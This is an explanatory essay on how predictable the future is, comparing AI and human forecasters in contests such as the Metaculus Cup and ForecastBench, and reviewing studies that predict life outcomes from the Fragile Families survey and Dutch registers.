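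The questions may be hard partly because of how the researchers wrote them. To produce questions whose answer was no, they altered the findings of real papers. One question asked whether a method would affect certain brain receptors without strengthening pain relief in mice, when the real study had found that it did strengthen pain relief. A forecaster would have to guess which of two very similar claims a particular laboratory had tested, and even an excellent scientist might do little better than chance.

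The models also predicted that advances would come later than they did. GPT-5.4's median error was 6.5 months and GPT-4o's was 26 months. For example, GPT-5.4 expected a finding about opioid drugs in November 2029, but it appeared in December 2025. However, the test includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose ten equally difficult discoveries arrive at random over the next ten years, and a forecaster sensibly puts each about five years away. If we check her predictions after two years and count only the discoveries made so far, they will all look too late. The models may be too cautious about scientific progress, but this test would make even a good forecaster look too cautious.

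Wu and colleagues also varied the evidence available to the models for 500 of the advances. Each model answered with no search, with a search limited to material from before its cutoff, and with an unlimited search that could find the published result. When GPT-5.4 had to date advances that came after its cutoff, the limited search improved its score by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the unlimited search added another 0.44.

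The paper calls the second figure a "forecasting gap" and concludes that good scientific forecasting takes more than access to existing knowledge. But an unlimited search lets the model look up the answer, so the gap includes everything that no one could have known in advance. It would be large even for a perfect reasoner if the date of a discovery depends on chance events in the laboratory or on how long reviewers take.

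Wu and colleagues gave people the same material as GPT-4o for 100 advances in AI research, to find out whether the older evidence allowed better forecasts. People answered 73% of yes/no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and 67% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 40% for GPT-4o. If these results are sound, GPT-4o failed to use a lot of evidence that could have improved its forecasts.

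However, GPT-4o is an old model. It scored 53% on the full set of multiple-choice questions, far below GPT-5.4, which the study did not compare with people. The participants also answered after many of the advances had happened. Wu and colleagues asked them to skip anything they recognised, but someone who follows AI research may half-remember a result without knowing where the memory came from. The human advantage may therefore come partly from leaked information, which also makes AI forecasters look better than they are.

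## Predicting people when data are plentiful

The AI models in these experiments often forecast badly because they lacked recent news. Sociologists, by contrast, know a great deal about the people whose lives they try to predict, but their predictions are still poor.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Since around 2000, researchers have followed thousands of American families from the birth of a child, including an unusually large number with unmarried parents. They interviewed the parents, the child's teacher and eventually the child, and visited the home to test the child and note the conditions there. By the time the children were nine, the researchers had 12,942 variables on each family.

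*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest built on these data, the Fragile Families Challenge. The organisers asked researchers to predict six things about each family when the child was 15: the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), how much material hardship the household suffered, whether it had been evicted, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had taken part in job training. The 160 teams that submitted valid entries had childhood data for 4,242 families and the age-15 results for half of them, so they could learn how the two were related. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose results the teams had not seen.

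The score, $R^2$, compares a forecaster's squared errors with those of someone who predicts the average for everyone:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{squared error of the forecasts}}{\text{squared error of always predicting the average}}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best score for grades was 0.19, so the typical error was still 90% as large as it would have been if the team had predicted the average grade for every child.

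For yes/no outcomes, $R^2$ measures the fraction by which a forecaster lowers the Brier score obtained by always predicting the base rate. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* reports that about 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. Predicting a 6% chance for every family would give a Brier score of 0.056, and an $R^2$ of 0.05 would lower that only to 0.054.

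The organisers also tried a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her education, her marital status at the birth, and the outcome, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The best entries, some of which used thousands of variables and elaborate machine learning, were only slightly more accurate than this model, and many were less accurate.

The errors are hard to blame on the teams. They used very different methods, yet even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. They also failed on the same families, mostly those with unusual results, such as children with very high or very low grades. We would expect this if the data contained little information about the outcomes, because sensible forecasters would then all stay near the average. But it is also possible that every team missed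 the same pattern.

Six outcomes are also a small sample of those one might want to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median $R^2$ was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, including whether the child's parents were married to each other ($R^2$ of 0.63), the child's height (0.62) and the household's income (0.53).

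Even the successes owed little to clever methods. A model that used only a child's sex and height for age at nine predicted height at 15 as well as the best of the thousands of models. Across all outcomes, the median gain over a single-variable model was 0.01. On the outcomes shared with the contest, the results were about as good as the winners', although Cantrell and colleagues had spent hundreds of hours cleaning the data. They have so far used only half of the families, and they did not test language models.

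### What the families said

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They focused on children whose grades were much better or worse than the winning model had predicted. Each lead interviewer did not know how the child had done.

Some children's lives changed after the data ended at age nine. Bella had a settled childhood and parents with steady jobs. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to fail at school. Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. In the term when his grades were measured, he worked in the basement and played video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but his was 1.75.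 His grades recovered after his mother sent him back upstairs.

In other cases the relevant facts already existed, but the researchers had not asked about them in the survey or had recorded them too crudely. When Lola was small and her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning, and her grandparents lent their address so that she could attend a better school. Her grades averaged 3.75 instead of the predicted 3.04. At age nine, Hennessey had told the researchers that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In fact they fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Her grades averaged 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71.

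Finally, the teams had too few families to learn from. If each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived, so no child in the data had an exact match. Even if an expert could reduce the list to 1,000 variables and allow them to interact only in pairs, a model would have to estimate 500,500 quantities from 2,121 children.

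A better reasoner could do almost nothing to account for the death of Bella's father or for Charles's basement when predicting their grades. In Nautilus' *Can the path of a child’s life*, Lundberg says of a parent's death that there are "no machine learning or computational methods that can make prediction better". A very good forecaster might notice that a father's health put him at some risk of dying, but this would shift the predicted grade only slightly.

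She could infer more about Hennessey. Thousands of other answers, including those from Hennessey's mother and teachers, might have shown that this "not very close" meant a worse relationship than it usually does. Lola's neighbour would be harder to infer, although a child who attends school regularly despite a chaotic home probably has help from someone.

Intelligence could help most with the shortage of cases. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out half a million quantities from 2,121 children alone, but she wouldn't have to if she already knew from other research how divorce, illness or a change of school usually affects children. Lundberg and colleagues see no sign that experts have enough knowledge of this kind. An AI that had read all the research might have more of this knowledge than any one expert, but only if the research contains it.

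The interviews are weaker evidence about how much accuracy a fuller survey would add. People who know an outcome can easily find a cause for it, and many children lose a parent without failing at school. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions. Different things mattered in almost every family. In one, a landlord had built a gym in the basement for a teenager who loved fitness.

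### National registers and language models

Some countries keep detailed records of every resident, which largely solves the shortage of cases. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) introduced life2vec, a model that treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. Its data were Danish records of health, education, work, income and addresses, dated to the day. The paper reported that the model beat earlier methods "by a wide margin" in predicting outcomes from early death to details of personality.

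Other researchers have looked for better evidence about each person. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used essays written by British people born in 1958. It found that the essays predicted these outcomes about as well as the writers' genes or expert judgement did, and sometimes better.

Yan and Rahal (2024) cite work of this kind in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* to dispute the idea that lives are unpredictable. They argue that error is irreducible only relative to the evidence at hand, so lives that are hard to predict now may be "trivial to predict in the future". In their view, nobody can know how close we are to the limit of prediction, because nobody knows what researchers will be able to measure. Until recently, for example, researchers could not measure the chemical changes that switch genes on and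 off.

They are right that a low score in one contest does not prove a permanent limit. But most of the improvement they foresee would come from measuring more, which supports the view that evidence is what forecasters of human lives lack. Intelligence could supply only their third source of improvement, a better model of the same data.

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a Dutch contest that was an unusually demanding test of both hopes. In it, 147 researchers used information from 2020 or earlier to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used national registers covering nearly six million people. All teams could use a long-running survey, in which 1,382 people had a known outcome.

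The contest used the F1 score, which combines the share of actual parents a model finds with the share of its predicted parents who had a child. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts such as age, education and partner | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| What people said they intended | – | 0.64 |
| Language model | 0.57 | – |
| Life-event sequence model | 0.57 | – |
| Best entry | 0.59 | 0.76 |
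| Estimated ceiling | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

Sivak and colleagues note that the best entries scored three times as high as the model with only basic facts. This comparison overstates how good the entries were, because the basic model predicted a birth only when one seemed more likely than not, which is rare. Predicting a child for everyone would have beaten the basic model, scoring about 0.26 on the registers and 0.36 on the survey.

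The best register model identified 64% of the people who had a child, but 45% of the people it predicted would have one did not. This model, an ordinary method based on decision trees, did slightly better than the language model and the sequence model, a version of life2vec. Data on more people would hardly have helped, since the gains became marginal after about 100,000.

The survey model did at least as well as the register model with data on a tiny fraction of the people. Part of its lead arose only because births were more common among the people surveyed. After Sivak and colleagues corrected for this, its score fell to 0.63, close to the register model's 0.59. But when they compared the two models on the same people, the survey model still had smaller errors.

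Its advantage came largely from asking people whether they intended to have a child, and when. This question alone gave a score of 0.64, and most of the survey entries scored no higher, although they used the other variables as well. When the researchers removed the question from two good models, accuracy dropped sharply, so the other variables could not make up for its loss.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated the highest score anyone could have achieved. They simulated a population in which everyone's plans were known and the only uncertainty came from how long conception takes, whether the pregnancy survives and whether contraception fails. Even then, the highest possible score was between 0.86 and 0.96, depending mainly on how many births result from failed contraception.

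A better reasoner could gain less than the full gap between 0.76 and this ceiling, because the true ceiling must be lower. In the simulation, nobody changes their mind and every couple who wants a child tries continuously for three years, whereas real couples separate, fall ill or lose their jobs. Nobody has a good estimate of how much lower the true ceiling is.

By 2026, accuracy on the American data had barely improved. On the Dutch data, the new kinds of model did no better than the old ones, though the contest took place in 2024 and language models have improved greatly since. Several groups are working on language models that predict life outcomes. Satish, Hafner and colleagues, in *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, turned the records of six million Dutch people into written summaries, which they call "books of life", and trained a language model on them. *LifeSentence*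 (2026) applies a similar approach to German survey data. A model also trained on accounts of millions of other lives could in theory need fewer examples, but it would have to win an open contest like the Dutch one clearly to show that this works in practice.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

People knew whether they wanted a child, but no register recorded it. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote about this kind of knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that central planning, in which a government decides what an economy should produce, could not succeed because the facts planners needed did not exist in any one place.

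His examples included a shipper who earns a living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers and an estate agent who knows which properties are available this week. Their knowledge is local, soon out of date and mostly lost when officials combine it into statistics. It can still guide markets, because people act on it and their actions change prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers worldwide use less of it without having to know why it is scarce.

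In the 1960s another economist, Oskar Lange, answered that a computer could now solve a planner's equations in less than a second. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks planning fails for lack of calculating power, but it doesn't answer Hayek, who would have asked where the numbers in the equations came from.

*Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises a working paper in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies Hayek's argument to AI. Sunstein thinks AI is unlikely to predict even a coin toss any time soon, because too many variables affect it. He also asks whether an AI could predict that two people will fall in love. That may depend on what happened to them as children and on the weather that morning, so predicting it would require an almost unlimited amount of data. He expects prediction to be harder still when many people influence one another, as in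 politics or fashion. He concludes that AI will struggle as central planners did, "not because it is AI but because it does not have enough data".

Sunstein's other main example is the Fragile Families Challenge, in which teams predicted six years ahead and did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. The Regulatory Review wrongly describes them as predicting the following year and doing only slightly better than chance. Both differences weaken the example. Six years leaves far more time for accidents than one, and a forecaster may do little better than a good simple model while doing much better than chance.

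Sunstein accepts that AI can sometimes forecast better than people, that it may recognise when something is impossible, and that with enough data it might give an accurate range of probabilities even for a complex system. Such a range is most of what anyone could ask of a forecaster. But he argues that for some questions the range will never become narrow enough to be useful. This seems right for romance but is much less clear for, say, next month's demand for bread.

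Those who think AI could make planning work can answer that the world has changed since 1945. Ships now broadcast their positions, and booking systems record how much space is left on board. Within seconds, shop tills, phones and sensors collect facts that once existed only in somebody's head. Officials had to throw away most local detail because they could only handle totals, whereas an AI can read a million informal messages without first reducing them to a statistic. A planner would also need to know only as much as prices reveal, and prices leave out a lot.

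This reply is strong for the shipper, whose special knowledge is now largely in a database. It is weaker for knowledge that doesn't exist until someone has to make a choice. Until flour doubles in price, a baker may not know what she would do. People also have reasons to hide what they know. A factory manager who expects the planner to base next year's target on this year's output will not report how much more the factory could produce.

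The Dutch results give some support to each side. Researchers could find out what people knew about their own plans just by asking them, but could not get the same information from even an entire country's records.

Hayek's argument is also a bigger problem for planners than for forecasters. A planner who abolished markets would lose the prices that carry everyone's local knowledge, whereas a forecaster can leave the markets alone and read the prices. The forecaster can then use what a shipper knows without having heard of him.

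### Forecasts that change what people do

Forecasters of human affairs face another difficulty that weather forecasters don't. As Brenner puts it, carrying an umbrella won't keep it from raining, but governments and companies react to one another's moves. They may also react to a forecast.

Suppose that a city publishes a daily forecast of the chance of a traffic jam on its main bridge. If it published nothing, there would be a jam on 80% of evenings. But drivers read the forecast, and the higher it is, the more of them take another road. Say that when the city announces a probability $p$, the actual probability of a jam becomes

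$$g(p)=0.8-0.6p$$

A traffic forecast can turn out wrong because drivers believe it. Suppose the chance of a jam is 80% if the city announces nothing. If the city announces 80%, so many drivers stay away that the chance falls to 32%. If it then announces 32%, drivers return and the chance rises to 61%.

A forecast is stable if it remains true after everybody has heard it, so that $g(p)=p$. Here the stable forecast is 50%, because when the city announces it, just enough drivers stay away to make the chance of a jam 50%.

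The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that this works quite generally. If a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome, at least one stable forecast must exist. This is because, as the announced probability rises smoothly from 0 to 100%, the actual probability can't be below it at the start or above it at the end, so the two must be equal at some point.

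The stable forecast can be much less informative than a private one. If the city kept its forecast of 80% private, its expected Brier score would be 0.16. Publishing the stable forecast of 50% raises this to 0.25, which someone who knew nothing could get by always forecasting 50%, even though the city understands its drivers perfectly. Publishing 80% would be far worse, at 0.45. The city may not mind the worse score, since it presumably wanted fewer jams rather than accurate forecasts.

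If people react abruptly to a forecast, there may be no forecast that stays correct once it is published. Suppose every driver uses the same app, which routes them away from a bridge whenever the city announces a 50% or higher chance of a jam. Suppose also that the chance of a jam is 10% if the city announces at least 50%, and 90% if it announces anything less. Any number the city publishes will then be wrong, and no amount of intelligence can find a correct one. The city could still make a correct forecast and keep it secret, or tell different drivers different things.

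There may also be several stable forecasts. If depositors hear that their bank will probably fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure, but if they hear that it is safe, they leave their money there. A published forecast of either a 5% or a 95% chance of failure could therefore prove accurate, so the forecaster would be choosing the outcome as much as predicting it.

To find a stable forecast, the forecaster must know how people will respond to forecasts, which is the function $g$ in the example. The forecaster has to learn this by observing people, who may respond differently once they know how good the forecasts are. A rival who wants to be unpredictable is even harder to predict. If a goalkeeper could always foresee where a striker will aim, a striker who knew this would do best to choose at random, and the goalkeeper could then predict no better than chance.

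Forecasts of individual lives can defeat themselves in a more welcome way. Yan and Rahal hope accurate predictions will let someone step in before a bad outcome. If a school had foreseen that Hennessey would fail and had found her somewhere calmer to live, she might have passed. The forecast would then have looked wrong, and anyone scoring it would need to know what the school had done.

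## AI in live forecasting contests, and how much room is left above the best humans

Live contests are the safest way to compare AI forecasters with skilled people, because answers can leak into tests on past events. By late 2026 the two groups were about equally accurate on questions that mostly settled within a few months. Nobody knows how much of the remaining error better forecasting could remove, so it is much less clear whether AI will pull far ahead or stall near the human level.

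### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus holds a seasonal cup in which people and AI systems answer the same fifty or so questions. In summer 2026 these included how much Brent crude oil would cost and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Entrants whose forecasts were closest to the truth for longest won the most points. On 5 September an AI won for the first time, as Hindustan Times reported, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

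Earlier in the summer, Metaculus users gave AI only a 15% chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the spring cup, people took the top two places and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third.

However, luck matters a lot over fifty questions. Only two of the people who finished in the top ten in spring were in the top ten partway through the summer, and one of Preseen's AIs was down at about 40th. Among hundreds of entrants, the winner will usually be lucky as well as good. The best human forecasters don't necessarily enter, either. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with Preseen, compares such placings to "exhibition results".

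Rankings can also mislead because many entrants answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own research, describes a simple bot that came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring cup, which put it in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot ranked 33rd among those too, slightly below the middle.

### Professionals and bots on the same questions

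Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison, described in its *FutureEval Spring Results*. Between January and April 2026, ten professional forecasters with excellent records answered 99 questions that Metaculus also put to 173 bots. Metaculus picked a team of ten bots by ranking them on other questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the shared ones. It then combined each team's forecasts into one, usually by taking the median.

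The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes, without seeing the professionals' forecasts. If the bots gave probability $b$ to what actually happened and the professionals gave it $h$, the bots' score on that question was

$$100\ln\frac{b}{h}$$

so zero means that the teams did equally well and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

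| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6 |

In spring 2025, when the professionals gave the true answer to a yes/no question a 70% chance, a typical bot forecast would have been about 57%. In summer 2026, it would have been 69.8%. The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026). A rough uncertainty range, calculated from the p-value Wilson reports, is wide enough that either the bots or the professionals could have been better.

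The best professionals may still be ahead as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten outscored every bot, and in summer four did. The professionals won 64% of the shared questions in spring, but when the bots won, they tended to win by larger margins. The bots did better on questions that asked for a number and worse on yes/no and multiple-choice questions, but only 27 questions were numeric and 9 were multiple-choice.

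The gap between AI and professional forecasters closed faster than expected. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the professionals by mid-2027. That projection was for ordinary models given a standard prompt, but the best bots also use a program that guides a model through many rounds of research.

### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, the public question set on which Bridgewater tested its forecaster, has many more questions than the cup. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reported that when ForecastBench began, the best models did only about as well as members of the public and significantly worse than superforecasters. A year later, Lu found that the best models seemed to beat the crowd on 464 Metaculus questions but were still well behind the experts.

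In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Half of the benchmark's questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often concern one-off events. AI had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and in July a system from Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions. The dataset result is less surprising, because computers are good at looking up data and working out base rates.

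The comparison has a serious weakness because the superforecasters last answered in July 2024 and have never faced the same questions as the new AI systems. The Institute adjusts statistically for how hard each set of questions was, but concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the superforecasters of 2024 had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. It also said that AI had not equalled the superforecasters in its own client work, although it called this a small sample. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had earlier complained that the comparison was unfair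 to the AIs. ForecastBench compares each AI with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than most of the group's members.

Good Judgment also suspects that the AIs mostly copy market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the price from ten days before the forecast is due, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested this suspicion by comparing 527 entries with the market price. It found that 442 did significantly worse and that none clearly did better after allowing for the number of entries tested.

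Cassi's system and the superforecasters both scored better than the market price. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have since settled, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100 (lower is better), a lead of 0.017. Cassi's lead over the market on its own questions was 0.022. For comparison, across more than 3,000 questions, market prices scored only 0.008 better than prices from ten days earlier. If the leads are real, good forecasters gained more from careful thought and research than the market gained from ten days of news. But the superforecasters' lead could plausibly be as small as 0.002.

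### How the winners gain an edge

Much of the improvement comes from finding more evidence. For one cup question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in PDFs on the Ethiopian election board's website. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. A person could have done either, but few would have taken the trouble for one question out of fifty. Telling the Future estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take its author a week.

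Companies also look for evidence that their rivals lack. The British start-up Mantic gives its system specialised, paywalled datasets that ordinary models can't easily reach, according to Hindustan Times. Preseen is trying to score news commentators on their past predictions to decide which of them to trust. Developers can also test a system on past events, using only information from before each one, and try again whenever it does badly. Human forecasters can't practise repeatedly on the same event in this way because they remember the outcome.

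Surveys of people who build bots for Metaculus suggest which habits matter. In autumn 2025, prize winners' bots typically called a language model 28 times per question, compared with 7 times for the others. About 40% of the top 15 calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half of the winners. Bots that used more research sources also scored better. These are correlations from 39 replies, and a similar survey in spring 2026 found nothing significant after Metaculus adjusted for the number of factors it had tested.

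More reasoning also makes AI forecasts more accurate. Metaculus ran two versions of each of eight models, and the version that reasoned more before answering scored higher every time. The difference was large for GPT-5.1, which scored 11.3 points with more reasoning and 4.6 with less. The two versions differed mainly in how much they reasoned, so the extra accuracy probably did not come from extra news. This is some of the best evidence that AI forecasters in 2026 were still making reasoning errors that could be removed.

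The richest companies don't dominate. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars building the bot that won the summer cup. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Either the start-ups' special data and methods matter less than the general ability of the models, which everyone can buy, or fifty questions are too few to show the difference.

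Some developers have also made a lot of money. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains why such profits need not mean that an AI forecasts better than the best people. A skilled person may need several hours to find a mispriced market and work out what to bet, while an AI can check hundreds of markets a week. The founder did not think he could do it again, because his system had already taken most of the easy profits. We also don't hear about the traders who lost money.

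Still, these profits are evidence that forecasts can be more accurate than market prices. If a trader repeatedly makes money from public information, the prices must have contained reasoning errors. Those errors may have been mostly in small markets that few people watched, and AI may do no better than the price in large ones. Good Judgment cites a test by the *Financial Times* in which an AI system predicted American interest-rate decisions only as well as the markets did, and its written explanations showed that it had relied on market prices.

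Good Judgment says that superforecasters beat the market on the same decisions. In September 2025, for example, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a 92% forecast would still have earned a Brier score of 0.0064, where 0 is perfect. It would take many such successes to show that the superforecasters knew something the market didn't and weren't just overconfident and lucky.

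### Questions that take years to settle

Almost everything we know about AI forecasters concerns the near future. Metaculus Cup questions resolve within about four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons.

Forecasts generally get worse as the event gets further away, because more can happen in the meantime. But skill can make up for months of missing news. In a 2015 study that Hindustan Times describes, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

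This is a much bigger benefit than the few extra days that better measurements add to a weather forecast. But the ordinary forecasters may simply have been reasoning badly, which would have made it easy to improve on them, so we can't assume that an even better forecaster would see 1,500 days ahead.

There is little evidence about how well even people forecast over longer periods. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about risks such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025 and found the two groups did about equally well. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people are still better than AI at predicting events years away, but nobody has had time to test this properly.

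Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked how likely it was that by 2040 Americans would catch half as many colds and similar infections as they do now. One AI system gave 7%, another 8.8%, and a human superforecaster 5–10%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, since a system producing nonsense would be unlikely to match the others. But all three may have relied on the same published facts and the same expectation of slow change, so they could all be wrong together.

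According to a November 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved mathematics problems, by the end of the year. This may be because good forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust only slightly, which works badly when change is accelerating. The failures may also all reflect a single mistake about AI rather than a general weakness in forecasting.

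Better evidence will come slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announces a contest for people and AI that will open in early 2027, with all questions settled by the end of that year. The contest will test forecasts up to a year ahead, but its roughly 35 questions are too few to separate two forecasters of similar ability.

### Forecasting what would happen if

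Decision-makers often want a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another occurs. A government might ask how crime would change if it cut spending on the police. In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute in about late 2025, AI did notably worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers told Alexander that they expect steady improvement, but that AI was probably still behind the best superforecasters.

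Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what an event would cause. Suppose a bad economy makes voters turn to the opposition, and the economy stays bad after the election. The forecast "if the opposition wins, the economy will probably be bad" is then correct, although the opposition did not cause the bad economy. To find out what an opposition victory would change, a forecaster has to compare worlds with and without it that are alike in every other important respect.

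An AI could try to forecast an election and the economy together by making a separate forecast for each combination of circumstances. Ten yes/no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which a machine could work through but no person would. The method fails, however, if the forecaster leaves out a circumstance that affects both the election and the economy.

Scoring such forecasts is also difficult because we see only one of the possible outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again many times, which shows them the effect of the decision and the true range of outcomes.

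### How much room is left?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. They believe most of the remaining error is irreducible, so a better reasoner could remove little of it.

Their prediction has held so far. An AI has won a cup, but no controlled comparison shows AI clearly ahead of a team of professionals. Their reason for the prediction has less support. The bots were far behind a year earlier and have now caught up, which we would see whether they were about to reach a limit or go on to pass the professionals. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to tell us which.

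Daniel Reeves also expects AI forecasting to stop improving near the human level. A 2010 study he co-wrote found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on box-office takings. If a market of informed people barely beats a simple model, both may already be close to the best possible forecast.

Alexander puts the chance that AI will forecast far better than the best humans at about 70%. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he first argues that the study's percentages make the market's improvement over the simple formula look smaller than it was. In sport, the formula used home advantage and each team's win-loss record. Adding the records to home advantage improved the forecasts by 0.8 percentage points, and switching from the formula to the market improved them by another 0.4. The market's extra knowledge therefore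 helped half as much as knowing how good the two teams were.

He also argues that sport is unusually hard to predict because people design it that way. Leagues limit what teams can pay players and let weak teams choose new players first, since few people would watch a match with an obvious winner. The film formula, by contrast, already used data on how many cinemas would show each film and how many people were searching for it online, which is most of the information useful for the prediction.

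These are good reasons not to apply the figures for sport and film to world affairs. But governments put great effort into surprising their rivals, so some geopolitical events may be as hard to predict as a football match.

Alexander next argues from Brier scores. In the sports data, the market scored 0.04 better than someone who always says 50%, while professional forecasters on Metaculus score 0.13 better than that same baseline. Skilled people have therefore removed about three times as much uncertainty in world affairs as in sport.

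The comparison does show that world affairs are more predictable than sport, but much of the difference comes from easy questions. About two thirds of yes/no questions on Metaculus turn out to be no, and someone who knows only this and always answers 33% scores 0.22 instead of 0.25. That accounts for 0.03 of the 0.13. One of Alexander's examples is whether the United States will bomb Canada in the next month. Anyone who reads newspapers can score almost 0.25 better on that question than someone who says 50%. More importantly, we can't use the amount of error people have already removed to estimate how much of the rest is removable.

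### Testing Alexander's estimates

To estimate how far AI might go, Alexander uses a scale based on Metaculus's scores.

| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best ordinary AI model | 20 |
| Best specialised AI forecaster | 30 |
| Professional forecasters | 35 |
| Best human team in ideal conditions | 40–50 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

For his first estimate, he assumes that AI will improve on the best humans by as much as markets improved on statistical models in the 2010 study. He calculates that this would give a score of 56.

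A rough check gives a figure much lower than 56. The study measured root-mean-square error, which for yes/no questions is the square root of the Brier score, so reducing it by 3–6% reduces the Brier score by 6–12%. Professionals are 65 points short of a perfect score. If AI closed 6–12% of that gap, it would reach only 39 to 43. To reach 56, it would need to cut the root-mean-square error by about 18%. Metaculus bases its scale on logarithmic scores rather than Brier scores, but this can hardly explain so large a difference.

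His second estimate uses Samotsvety, a forecasting team whose members say they consistently beat ordinary superforecasters. He says AI would reach 65 if it beat Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats the professionals. He seems to place Samotsvety at 50, the top of his range for the best human team, which is 15 points above the professionals and 15 below 65. If Samotsvety is at 40 instead, the same reasoning gives 45 for AI.

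With the less generous numbers, both estimates put AI only slightly above the best human team. Neither is evidence of where the ceiling is, because both assume that one more improvement of a familiar size is possible. Alexander presents them as guesses.

He also compares forecasting with chess, where AI first beat the human champion in 1997 and has since become far better than any person. But success at chess depends on reasoning alone, while a forecaster usually lacks some of the facts that will decide the outcome.

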